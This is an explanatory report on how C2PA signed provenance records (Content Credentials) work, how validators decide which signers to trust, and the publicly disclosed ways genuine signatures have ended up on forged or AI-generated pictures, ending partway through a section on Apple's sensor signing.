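# Securing signed provenance records against forgery and failures of trust

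## What does a signed provenance record prove, and what did NIST find unsolved?

A digital file's provenance is the history of which device or program made it, when, and how it was later edited. Photo files have carried notes about their provenance for decades, but anyone with free software can rewrite them. A signed provenance record adds a digital signature that lets software detect later changes to the notes or the picture. The main specification for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Engineers call such a record a manifest, though the public knows it as Content Credentials.

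Manifests now reach ordinary phone users. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach one to every photo from their camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). OpenAI pairs manifests on its AI images with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, according to TNW's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Since September 2026, Google Messages on Android has displayed the records under "How this was made", although Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, cautioned that the app cannot establish whether a picture is real. In October 2026, the UK government began a trial on some of its own posts. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* promised that the public could use the records to check that a post comes from government and that nobody has misleadingly altered it. Apple instead has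 the image sensor itself sign the pixels in an opt-in mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, and Apple (2026) criticized C2PA-based products for attaching provenance only after capture.

Two years before the British trial, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed the points at which signed records could fail.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

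When a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street on a phone that supports C2PA, the phone's software first computes a hash of the image file. The hash is a short number calculated from the file's bytes, 256 bits long under the common SHA2-256 method. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

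The software then writes the manifest, which consists mostly of assertions, or statements about the file. In an example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera records information about itself, a thumbnail of the picture, and the hashes that tie the picture and manifest together. C2PA (2025) requires two of the 20 standard assertions: a list of actions such as "created" or "edited", and the hash that binds the manifest to the file. That hash cannot cover the manifest that contains it, so the software skips that part of the file when computing the hash. It may also skip some older kinds of metadata. Each skipped part is called an exclusion range.

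Next comes the signature. The phone holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The software hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a short document, the claim, and feeds the claim and the private key into a signing algorithm. With H for the hash function:

claim = [ H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), … ], where one of the assertions contains H(image)

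signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can later run Verify(public key, claim, signature), which succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that claim. Because each hash is included in the next layer, one signature protects the picture and all the statements about it.

A public key is only a number, so the reader also needs a certificate showing whose it is. A certificate authority (CA), an organization that checks signers, signs the certificate, which states that the public key belongs to a particular signer for a set period. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way. The phone adds the certificate to the manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file. A time-stamp is a signed statement, usually from an independent server, that certain data existed at a given time. Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, for instance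 because someone stole the signer's private key.

The signer is usually the hardware or software that produced the manifest, not the photographer. C2PA has based trust on that hardware or software since version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, and a person's or newsroom's name can appear only through an optional extra assertion. The signature on the flood picture identifies a phone's camera app rather than a journalist.

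A reader later opens the picture in an app with a validator, the software that checks manifests. The validator recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. It checks the signature with the public key. Then it traces the certificate back to a CA and checks whether that CA is on its trust list, the authorities it accepts. C2PA calls a manifest "Well-Formed" if the software can read it without errors, "Valid" if the signature also matches and the certificate is in date and unrevoked, and "Trusted" if the certificate also leads back to a CA on the list.

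Once a photo has been edited, the reader's trust in its history depends a good deal on whoever signed last. If a picture editor crops the flood photo in a program that supports C2PA, the program writes a second manifest, signs it with its own key and keeps the first one as history. The reader's validator can compare only the newest manifest with the pixels, because the uncropped original is no longer in the file. For the earlier step, it relies on the editing program's note that the original passed its checks on import. If somebody cropped the picture in a program that keeps no records, the next signer implicitly vouches for that crop too, according to C2PA. A history can also start late. Google Photos, for example, adds a first manifest to an unsigned picture when the user saves an AI edit, according to Google's help page.

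### Three ways to falsify it

If someone repaints a single pixel of the flood picture, the recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one, and the validator reports a failure. NIST pointed out that a bare hash would offer little protection, because the forger could recompute it and overwrite the old value. In a manifest, however, a new hash changes the assertion, which changes the claim, so the old signature no longer matches. Honest copies can also fail the check. A social network changes the picture's bytes when it shrinks it for display, so a mismatch is evidence that the file changed but not that anyone meant to deceive.

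A more careful forger repaints half the street, discards the old manifest, writes a new one with the correct new hash, and signs it with a key they generated themselves. The hash and signature checks now pass. The forger can even put the phone maker's name on the certificate, since anyone can act as their own CA. But the certificate doesn't come from an authority on the trust list, so the result is "Valid" but not "Trusted". Only the check on the signer's identity fails, so the reader's protection depends on the trust list and on how clearly the app shows the problem. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this stripping and re-signing among the attacks to which C2PA manifests remain vulnerable.

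In the third case, a recognized signer signs something false. Someone tricks the camera app, which has a proper certificate, into signing an AI image with the assertion that the app photographed the flood last Tuesday. The hash matches, the signature verifies, and the CA is on the list, because no check compares the image with the real scene. This can also happen without any cheating. NIST gave the example of a camera whose built-in AI alters a picture before the camera signs it. The report compared the signature to a notary, who confirms that someone attested to a document at a certain time. A digital signature does this only if the clock was right.

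A valid signature from a trusted signer establishes who signed and that the covered bytes have not changed since. It does not establish that the signed statements are true, or that people will use the picture honestly afterwards. A genuine photograph of an old flood passes every check even under a caption about a new one. C2PA, which makes the system, writes that provenance information alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true ...". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

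Some of the public confusion, which Young and colleagues consider widespread, probably comes from the word "authenticity". C2PA defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the content truthfully represents real events, which is surely how most people will read a badge. The British government's promise has the same problem. A signature can support the claim that nobody altered a post after signing, but no validator judges whether an edit before signing was misleading.

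Anyone can also delete a manifest, and many platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads, so a missing manifest proves little.

### The four concerns in NIST AI 100-4

Most of NIST's report AI 100-4, published in November 2024, surveys watermarks, metadata and detectors of AI-generated content. Section 3.1.2.5, about a page long, covers the security of signed metadata. Its four concerns are about the people, companies and devices around the signature algorithms, not the algorithms themselves.

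The first problem lies in public key infrastructure, the system of certificate authorities (CAs) and the certificates they issue. CAs differ in how much proof of identity they demand, and attackers occasionally break into one and can then issue valid certificates in false names. Websites face the same risks, but NIST judged them harder to manage for signed files, partly because it is less clear how to treat certificates that have expired or been revoked. A browser checks a website's certificate when it connects, but a reader may check a photograph years after it was signed, when the certificate has expired as expected. If someone stole the signing key in the meantime, the validator has to distinguish signatures made before the theft from later ones.

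Attackers can also target the signing process itself. A malicious or compromised program can show its user one document, ask for the signing key, and use it to sign a different document. It can also add or remove data just before signing. Neither attack requires stealing the key or forging a certificate. A validator can't distinguish the result from the third case above, but here the signer is also a victim.

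NIST distinguished key-management problems by who holds the private key. An online service can keep its key on a guarded server, but a camera that works offline has to store the key internally, where it is easier to steal because everyone who buys the camera has physical access to it. The usual remedy is special hardware that stores keys and signs without releasing them, but NIST reported that some experts doubt it would be enough. Photographers who want to sign in their own names must apply for certificates and either protect their keys themselves or give them to someone they trust.

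Fourteen months later, Young and colleagues supported this concern, concluding that a conventional offline camera cannot deliver high-confidence provenance and that devices need a secure enclave, a walled-off part of the hardware, to make their records trustworthy. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers do not hold private keys, though they may try to get them, and C2PA treats keeping those keys secret as outside the scope of the specification. This is normal for a specification, but it means that key protection has to come from elsewhere, in practice from the separate conformance program through which C2PA approves products.

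The last concern is untrusted signing certificates, the problem in the second case, where the key was home-made. NIST was not very worried about detection, because a validator with a trust list will notice that it does not recognize the signer. The app's harder task is to make clear to users that a signature can be mathematically sound and still come from someone other than the person named. Elsewhere, NIST cited research in which people did not separate the credibility of the provenance record from the credibility of the picture. When the researchers marked a record as false or incomplete, people trusted the picture less than if they had seen no record, even when the picture was honest. If that effect is general, warnings about unknown signers will expose forgers but also reduce trust in the pictures of honest photographers who merely lack a certificate from a listed CA. NIST said that displaying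 flawed provenance data could be worse than displaying none.

### The research and testing NIST asked for

Because of these concerns, NIST asked for safer signing on devices, including protection of keys against theft, and a standard way to time-stamp a signature when an offline camera cannot reach a time-stamp server. To protect users' privacy and security, it asked for more thorough threat modeling, a systematic account of who might attack the tools and how. It also asked for further analysis and red teaming of C2PA, in which testers act as attackers, to find out whether the specification's assumptions hold and whether it meets its goals.

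That last request reflected how little evidence there was. In 2024 the main evaluation of C2PA was the coalition's own harms modeling. The coalition asked who might suffer if people misused the system or relied on it too much, and it listed harms such as loss of privacy, money or dignity. This does not show whether a forger can get a false picture past a validator. NIST noted that the method covers only possible downsides, not how well a scheme works, and recommended adding quantitative tests.

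A year later, C2PA (2025) acknowledged that it had not requested any independent review. It knew of two public ones, including the NIST report, which surveyed existing work and called for testing but did none. Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe their April 2026 study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The study is independent of the coalition, but its second author, Neal Krawetz, is a longstanding critic whose firm, Hacker Factor, publishes a rival signing format.

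## How does a validator decide which signers to trust?

Anyone can put any name on a certificate, and early validators displayed the name without checking who had written it. Leica's M11-P was the first camera to attach Content Credentials to its photos. In November 2023, soon after the M11-P's release, an experimenter took a picture with a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s games-console accessory, and signed it with a home-made certificate in the name "Leica Camera AG". The Verify website, run by the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, displayed Leica's red logo and reported that a Leica had taken the picture. The site had apparently matched the name without tracing the certificate to an authority. Krawetz later included the case in his slides, *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*.

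Krawetz recounts in *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (2024) that he explained the same weakness to the leaders of C2PA and the initiative in December 2023. Verify then began to label home-made certificates as coming from an "unknown source". On December 19, the initiative announced that the site now used a list of known certificates to stop people from imitating "known entities like Leica".

Krawetz tested the new arrangement in 2024. He set himself up as a certificate authority and, within minutes, signed pictures in the names of Adobe, Microsoft and Nikon. Verify marked them with a gray "unknown source" box, which he thought easy to overlook. The warning disappeared when he passed the fake Nikon picture through Microsoft Designer, an online image tool that signed its output. Verify then listed Microsoft as the signer and Nikon as the origin of the source picture. An unnamed person had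 used this weakness on an AI-generated picture of Tiananmen Square. Verify credited it to an Adobe Stock photo by Deng Xiaoping, the late Chinese leader, and did not indicate that AI was involved.

A trust list stops the simple impersonation but does less about the wrapped forgery. Microsoft's signature was genuine, so the outer check should succeed. Protection therefore depends on the importing program checking the earlier manifest and recording the failure, and on the validator then showing it. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, from about July 2026, Goedecke downloaded one of Krawetz's forgeries and found that it was reported as signed, but with an untrusted root. Goedecke concluded that Krawetz had been right in 2024 and that the official trust list had since dealt with the problem. One image is weak evidence for that, but it shows that at least one validator now catches a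 forgery that once passed.

### From trust list to product

The official C2PA trust list contains the certificates of authorities, not of cameras or apps. Each entry is a trust anchor, a certificate that the validator accepts without further proof. The authority behind it signs a certificate for one copy of a generator product, such as the camera app on a particular phone, sometimes through an intermediate certificate. That copy then signs manifests:

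authority's certificate (on the list) → product's certificate → signature on the manifest

A validator works through this chain backwards. It takes the product's certificate from the manifest, checks the signature on it against the issuer's public key, and repeats the check on each issuer's certificate until it reaches one on the list or runs out of issuers. A second list covers the authorities that certify time-stamp servers.

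Browsers and operating systems already carry lists of trusted certificate authorities for websites. Krawetz objected that C2PA asked the public to trust a private list instead of using these established ones. His analysis site had received more than 2,500 signed pictures by July 2024, and only one had a certificate that traced back to an authority on those lists. Even that picture's signature failed, because somebody had edited the picture after signing.

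C2PA answers that provenance is a different problem and that it needs to control who can issue Content Credentials. This is partly convincing, because a website's certificate shows who controls a web address, not whether a camera app guards its key. The older arrangement was also loose. Until the end of 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask the initiative to add it to the interim list. The simplest and cheapest kind was made for signing email. Verify took the signer's displayed name from the certificate's organization field, which some authorities checked more strictly than others. According to Perry and Scouten's *C2PA & CAWG* (2025), C2PA certificates have carried a C2PA-specific marking since July 2025 and do not work for other purposes.

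### Whose name is on the picture?

Because the certificate belongs to a product, a reader can easily credit the wrong party. Suppose a freelancer photographs a flood on a phone, a newspaper crops the picture in Photoshop, and a reader opens it in a validator. The newest signature comes from Adobe's software, so Adobe's name may be the only one the reader sees, even though Adobe did not take the picture, choose it or check the caption. Wagner (2025) found that C2PA's JavaScript library and the Verify site both revealed little about a signer beyond the organization's name.

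The opposite mistake is to believe a name that nobody checked. In a talk summarized in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), Scott Perry, who helped design the program, distinguished two kinds of statement. "Created" assertions, which C2PA's program covers, record what the product did, such as capturing or editing a picture. "Gathered" assertions come from people or organizations, as when a photographer states that he took the picture, and C2PA takes no responsibility for them. If an app prints the freelancer's name beside a badge for a trusted signature, a reader will naturally assume that the badge covers the name.

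A separate signature can support the name. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which is independent of C2PA, approved its first identity specification, *Identity Assertion*, in 2024. It lets the holder of a credential prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file. A news organization can use its own certificate to sign a statement containing the hash that binds the manifest to the picture. Most individuals have no certificate, so a platform such as Adobe can check their social media accounts or identity documents and sign on their behalf. The reader then depends on the platform's checks as well as the camera's.

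C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core specification leaves out attribution to protect privacy, which matters to a photographer who would be in danger if a picture carried their name. A validator must therefore decide separately whether to trust any identity information. C2PA says that the security of this information depends on which identity specification the creator chose, so a "Trusted" result for the product does not mean the person's identity can be trusted. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten still listed as upcoming an interim trust model for organizations' identity certificates, based largely on the system for email certificates.

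### The interim list and the files it left behind

The list that Verify adopted in December 2023 became the interim trust list. The initiative did not publish it until May 28, 2024, so for five months other developers could not reproduce Verify's decisions. When published, the list held root certificates for Microsoft, Leica, Adobe and Truepic (which sells signing tools), and individual certificates for nine more companies. Applicants asked to be added by email. Krawetz asked who reviewed the requests and by what criteria, and wrote that he had seen a handful of people apply but none get in.

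C2PA launched its official list with the conformance program in mid-2025 and froze the interim one on January 1, 2026. Certificates already on the interim list can still be used to sign files until they expire. C2PA promises that a file signed during a certificate's validity period will "always be considered valid against the legacy trust model", but a validator may ignore the interim list altogether, and one that uses both lists must show users which it relied on. One app could therefore show a flood picture signed in 2024 as trusted under the old rules, while another shows its signer as unknown. The certificate authority DigiCert (2026) warned developers in August that validators were relying increasingly on the official list, and that files signed outside it might not count as trusted in future.

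A validator that uses an older list can also fail to recognize a newly approved signer. After the interim list was frozen, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page still described Verify as using it, with a switch planned "at some point". If that was accurate, Verify could report a camera approved only under the new program as unknown.

Old files also need a time-stamp. Without one, a validator has no independent evidence that the product signed before its certificate expired, and C2PA acknowledges that the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

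### How a product gets its certificate

A company that makes a camera app starts its application to the C2PA conformance program with an expression-of-interest form. It then signs a legal agreement with C2PA that binds it to the program's rules and includes a dispute procedure. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists the evidence the company must supply, which consists of diagrams and documentation, including a completed security template. The template describes the product, the systems it relies on, how it generates and stores keys, and how it resists misconfiguration and abuse. Program staff resolve any questions with the applicant.

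The template is based on a list of threats that C2PA drew up. They include a stolen key, misuse of the signing product, tampering with a picture or its assertions as the product creates them, and an impostor posing as an approved app in an automated certificate request. Several match the concerns in NIST's report. The program sets requirements for each selected threat, and these become stricter at higher assurance levels.

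Of the two levels, Level 1 is the more flexible, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by SSL.com, a certificate authority on the official list. Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and what C2PA calls dynamic evidence. This evidence concerns the state of a particular device when it requests a certificate, and may take the form of an attestation, the device's own signed report. Static evidence describes the product's design and is assessed once, so it can't show whether a well-designed app is running on a phone that its owner has tampered with.

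The authority writes the level into the certificate. The level indicates the degree of confidence that the product signs only what it is meant to sign. C2PA sets a maximum for each product, but an individual copy may receive a lower level, presumably when its device cannot supply the required evidence. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

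After approving the app, C2PA issues a conformance letter, which the company takes to a listed authority. SSL.com, for example, asks for the letter and a certificate request containing the app's public key. It then checks that the company legally exists and that the certificate will go to the approved product. C2PA also adds the app to a public list of conforming products, which gives the app's maximum level and the file types it handles.

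Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the official trust list in about July 2026, but the number of authorities may be smaller because one authority can have several certificates. New authorities joined during the year. Tauth Labs, which sells content authentication to local governments and financial firms, announced in January that it was on the list. In February, seven weeks after the interim list closed, SSL.com said in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) that it was the first publicly trusted authority to issue production certificates under the new rules. The number of approved products changes as C2PA updates its online register, the Conformance Explorer.

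### Self-reporting and its critics

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that C2PA's approval of a product rested largely on what applicants reported about themselves. By their account, C2PA did not examine how a product worked or review its source code, and the program set no security requirements for validators. A product could therefore be on the approved list without following the specification.

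In May 2025, before C2PA's program launched, its designer, Perry, said that C2PA would rely on self-assertion because "we don't have an assurance mechanism in place yet", according to Trust over IP. Auditing was complex, and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA's public descriptions suggest more scrutiny. C2PA says the program helps ensure that any product displaying its badge "handles authenticity data accurately", and its FAQs mention "stringent" requirements and vetting.

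Golaszewski and colleagues write in the abstract of their full study that the program certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". This is too broad, because generator products have a published set of security requirements, and staff read the applicant's account of how the product meets them. The narrower complaint about validators holds up better. The initiative's outline of the program refers validator makers to a section on following the specification, while the security requirements document, judging by its title and contents, is for generator products. This gap matters because a validator with a faulty trust check can give users the wrong result even when signers have been careful.

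The study examined version 0.1 of the program. In slides from November 2025, Perry and Scouten tentatively scheduled version 1.0 for the second quarter of 2026 and said it would include four assurance levels and independent attestation of conformance. In August 2026, however, the Content Authenticity Initiative still described two levels and an application process based on documents, with no outside test or audit. C2PA has also said that the program "allows for" third-party testing, which is much weaker than requiring it. For now, a place on the products list mostly means that a company has made detailed, contractual promises to knowledgeable reviewers.

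### Who gets to decide?

Krawetz also objected to who controlled the interim list. A small group around Adobe and C2PA decided whose signatures counted, and in 2024 every company on the list belonged to the coalition. C2PA now publishes its requirements and does not demand membership, which partly answers the objection, but it still decides who qualifies. Its steering committee governs the program, and a task force whose co-chairs include employees of Google and Arm runs it. Google's phone was the first device to receive the top grade. I know of no evidence of favoritism, but outside assessors would make the question easier to settle.

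Cost is harder to judge. The specification is free to use, but each certificate authority sets its own prices. SSL.com offers one Level 1 certificate free for a year, along with 10,000 time-stamps. Paperwork may be the greater obstacle. SSL.com warns that applying can be complex, and it sells templates and expert help to customers on its premium plan. A three-person newsroom would struggle to document its own signing system, though it can use software that someone else has put through the program.

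For readers' software to recognize a newsroom by name, the newsroom needs an identity statement that the software accepts. The *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* would let the newsroom sign such statements on the authority of its web address, without going through a coalition. The validator would display the address, and the reader would decide whether to trust it. That would suit a local paper whose readers know its website, but it would also let a forger impersonate the paper using a web address one letter different, which vetting is meant to prevent.

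### When an authority fails

Every signature is only as reliable as the weakest authority on the list. A careless authority might skip the check on the conformance letter and issue a certificate to an app that C2PA never approved. An intruder who controlled an authority could issue one in the name of any camera maker, at either assurance level. In both cases the chain would lead to the trust list and the validator would report "Trusted". The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a check against the list of authorities, not the list of approved products, so the validator would not notice that a product was unapproved.

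In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, one of which covered every google.com address. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users, almost all of them in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not disclose the break-in. It had missed the Google certificate, which came to light in late August when an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

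Removal worked for browsers because a website can install a new certificate from another authority the same day, but a camera cannot re-sign photographs it took years earlier. If C2PA removed an authority and validators rejected every signature that traced back to it, they would reject honest photographs along with forgeries. To keep accepting older signatures, they would need the date the break-in began. Krawetz pointed out in 2024 that the specification let manifests remain valid after a later revocation, so a forgery made while its authority was still listed could stay valid forever. About seven weeks passed between the false Google certificate and DigiNotar's removal. A validator could not distinguish a forged photograph signed and time-stamped in such a gap from an honest one signed the same week.

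## How can a genuine signature end up on a false picture?

A forger can get a genuine signature on a false picture without breaking into a certificate authority or stealing a key. Protecting a private key means stopping anyone from copying it and from using it to sign the wrong data. If a company bolts its official stamp to a desk, nobody can carry it off, but an intruder who reaches the desk can still stamp any letter. Modern phones are good at preventing keys from being copied, but the forgeries of 2025 and 2026 exploited failures to stop keys from signing the wrong data.

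### Guarding a key inside a chip

In Google's Pixel 10, a separate security chip generates the camera app's keys, and the private keys never leave the chip. The phone then sends an attestation to Google's certificate authority. According to Lynch and Hanna, the authority uses it to check that the phone is genuine, that it started up in an approved version of Android, and that the chip generated the key. The authority also checks how recently the phone received security patches and which app requested the key. It issues a certificate only after these checks.

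Each key signs only one photo. Otherwise, anyone could compare public keys and link a photo posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's name. The authority also does not ask for a user account, so it can check the phone without learning whose it is.

These measures make a key very hard to copy and stop an impostor app from getting a certificate, but they do much less to control what the chip signs afterwards. The chip receives only the claim, whose hashes do not show whether the picture came through a lens, so the chip relies on the camera app and Android to supply genuine data. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that security is "fundamentally dependent on the integrity of the application and the OS", and that both need current patches.

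### Fooling the camera

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025, in what it called a beta version. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could blend a new shot with a picture already on the memory card without checking where that picture came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his first test, which used a picture showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!" from a second Z6III that had no signing function. The certified camera added nothing visible to the blend but signed it anyway, and the result passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

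That picture had come from a Nikon sensor. Later in September, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a passenger jet, using an exact digital copy rather than a photo of a screen. The image came out in two tones, which Horshack, in his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, blamed on a color conversion he had not had time to finish. The camera produced a valid signature for a picture it had not taken, without Horshack touching the key or the cryptography.

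PetaPixel discussed two repairs: the camera could refuse to sign multiple exposures, or refuse to blend in unsigned pictures. Neither would undo existing false signatures. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, but this only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service.

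Nikon then told registered users by email that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. It wrote that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest early users therefore lost their proof along with any forgers. But common validators did not check for revocation by default. Horshack said Nikon had done everything it possibly could.

Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on August 25, almost a year later, that the service was still disabled. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in the camera's October update, and the list includes neither a repair nor the return of signing. The repairs look simple, so the long delay may mean that Nikon found more to fix than one shooting mode.

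### Taking over the phone

The Nikon flaw was in a single feature. The security researcher David Buchanan (2026) instead attacked the operating system underneath the camera app, as he describes in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*. He published an AI-generated picture with a genuine Pixel Camera signature and a record that listed it as an unedited photo from the app. He also posted a video that YouTube labeled "captured with a camera", though no camera had captured it. Buchanan chose the Pixel Camera app because it had C2PA's highest assurance level.

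The private keys stayed in their chip throughout, but Buchanan gained full control of Android, which let him make the chip sign any data he liked as if the camera app had requested it.

Attestation missed the takeover because it covers the bootloader, the installed system and the patch date, none of which shows who controls the phone now. The usual way to take over an Android phone is to unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and install a modified system. An attestation reveals the unlocked bootloader, and Google then refuses to issue a certificate. But an attacker can also exploit a flaw in the running system. The bootloader is then still locked, the installed system is still the manufacturer's own, and the patch date is still recent, so the attestation is accurate even though the attacker controls the phone.

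In theory, patches close this gap, because once Google has fixed a flaw, its certificate authority can refuse phones that lack the fix. But when Buchanan wrote, anyone could download an attack that worked on fully patched Pixels, and he pointed out that governments and phone-forensics companies can stockpile such attacks privately. He had originally used a cheap physical attack on the phone's hardware, which is harder to fix with an update.

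His conclusion that C2PA on Android is "broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched" goes somewhat further than his evidence. Samsung stopped his original hardware attack on its phones with an update, so manufacturers can sometimes protect devices they have already sold. He reports trying the software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a, whereas Google's account of its protections concerns the Pixel 10. Still, on any model, if the chip signs whatever the operating system sends it, its signatures are only as trustworthy as the operating system.

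Google's privacy design probably also makes it harder to clean up after a forgery. Nikon could withdraw all the certificates on a camera, but withdrawing the certificate behind a forgery from a Pixel 10 affects only that picture. Google designed the system so that no one, including Google, can link that picture to others from the same phone.

Buchanan says the relevant parties had known about the problems for at least 90 days. On the day he published, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video, apparently because Google removed it, and he linked to another video. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have replied publicly. In October he wrote about manifest dates in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026).

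Hardly anyone making a casual fake would break into their own phone to sign it, as some developers have pointed out, and many people do not even bother to remove a visible watermark. These developers compared signatures to locks, which are useful even though burglars can pick them. But one compromised phone could sign pictures for anyone who uploaded them to a website, so the customers would need no skill. The forgers with the most to gain, such as a government fabricating evidence, can also go to the trouble of breaking into a phone. Google wants people to sort pictures into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without, and a forged proof becomes more useful as more people do this.

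### Signing half the story

The third route uses an editing program, so nobody has to fool a camera or break into a phone. Suppose an AI-generated picture has no manifest, and someone opens it in an editing program and crops it. The program signs a manifest recording that it edited the picture. That record is true, but a reader sees an ordinary edit and no mention of AI.

An invisible watermark in the pixels could reveal that a signed manifest omits a picture's AI origin. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested this on 500 generated pictures, each with a watermark identifying it as AI-made. The researchers signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the AI generator, and another with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. In the second set, the manifest and the watermark contradicted each other, yet each passed its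 own check. A validator examines the signature and a watermark detector examines the pixels, and the researchers knew of no deployed system that compared the two results.

The researchers therefore built a joint check that reports a contradiction when a file has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI, but the detector finds an AI watermark. The check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including copies that they had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot.

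The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had added the watermarks themselves and knew how to read them. Many AI pictures have no watermark. The paper cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, and other work in which attackers removed watermarks while keeping the picture looking good. The joint check can't distinguish a fake that has a valid manifest and no watermark from a genuine photograph.

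The researchers also signed their files with a home-made certificate, so a validator with a trust list would have reported the files as "Valid" but not "Trusted". They chose this because they were testing the omission, not the certificate, and they say the C2PA specification permits the omission. That is reasonable, but their test doesn't show how readily approved editing programs would produce such a manifest.

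A contradiction also does not show which signal is wrong. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. If the images had carried accurate camera manifests, a joint check would have reported them as contradictions too.

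### Using a watermark to find the manifest

In Microsoft's study, a validator instead uses the watermark to find a lost manifest. Young and colleagues compared manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks, and a service compares it with the codes in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint is meant to survive small changes to the picture, such as resizing.

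In the combination the study favors, a generator product creates and signs the manifest in a secure environment, a registry keeps a copy, and a watermark in the pixels carries an identifying number. If a social network strips the manifest, a validator can read the number and fetch the copy. According to the study, two results can give high confidence: a valid manifest attached to the file, and a watermark that leads to a valid manifest. Both require secure signing. A fingerprint match does not give high confidence, though it can help an investigator who is examining a disputed picture by hand.

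The link between a watermark and a manifest is open to attack. According to *Authenticated Contradictions*, C2PA acknowledges that someone could craft a picture to match another picture's fingerprint or watermark, so that the new picture inherits the other's history. Other researchers have transplanted watermarks from one picture to another. Young and colleagues warn that attackers could learn from a public watermark detector by repeatedly testing files on it. They want companies to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

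The study also examines "reversal attacks", which make synthetic media look authentic or authentic media look synthetic. The Nikon and Pixel forgeries made synthetic images look authentic, but the reverse can be much easier. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police beating a protester could use an AI editor to change a patch of sky, and the editor would correctly record the use of AI. If a platform shortens that record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole picture, even though every signature is valid and the beating happened.

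To reduce the confusion, Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited, with thumbnails of the source pictures when possible, and that platforms let users download the full manifest. They also suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would keep unreliable evidence away from people who might misread it, but it could also make honest pictures without strong provenance look suspicious. They acknowledge that problem and call for more research on how to display results.

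None of these combinations helps if the first manifest was false. A registry could store a manifest from a compromised phone, and a watermark could lead readers back to it. Young and colleagues write that certificates must accurately represent the security a device offers. Buchanan's forgery shows that the secure enclaves they want in cameras would have to protect both the key and the picture on its way from the sensor to the signature.

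### Signing at the sensor

Apple's Reference Image, the sensor-signing mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, tries to secure a picture before an attacker can replace it. Apple argues that in other systems, an attacker who controls the operating system, or who feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, may replace the picture before it is signed. But signing the sensor's raw output is not enough, because that output needs a lot of processing before it looks like a photograph. Apple therefore splits the work into two phases.

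In the first, the sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the sensor's firmware can alter them. The iPhone's separate security processor signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the digital zoom. The phone also collects signed time-stamps from Apple, on average every 15 minutes. It includes the last one before the shot and requests another afterwards, so the picture must have been taken between the two. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

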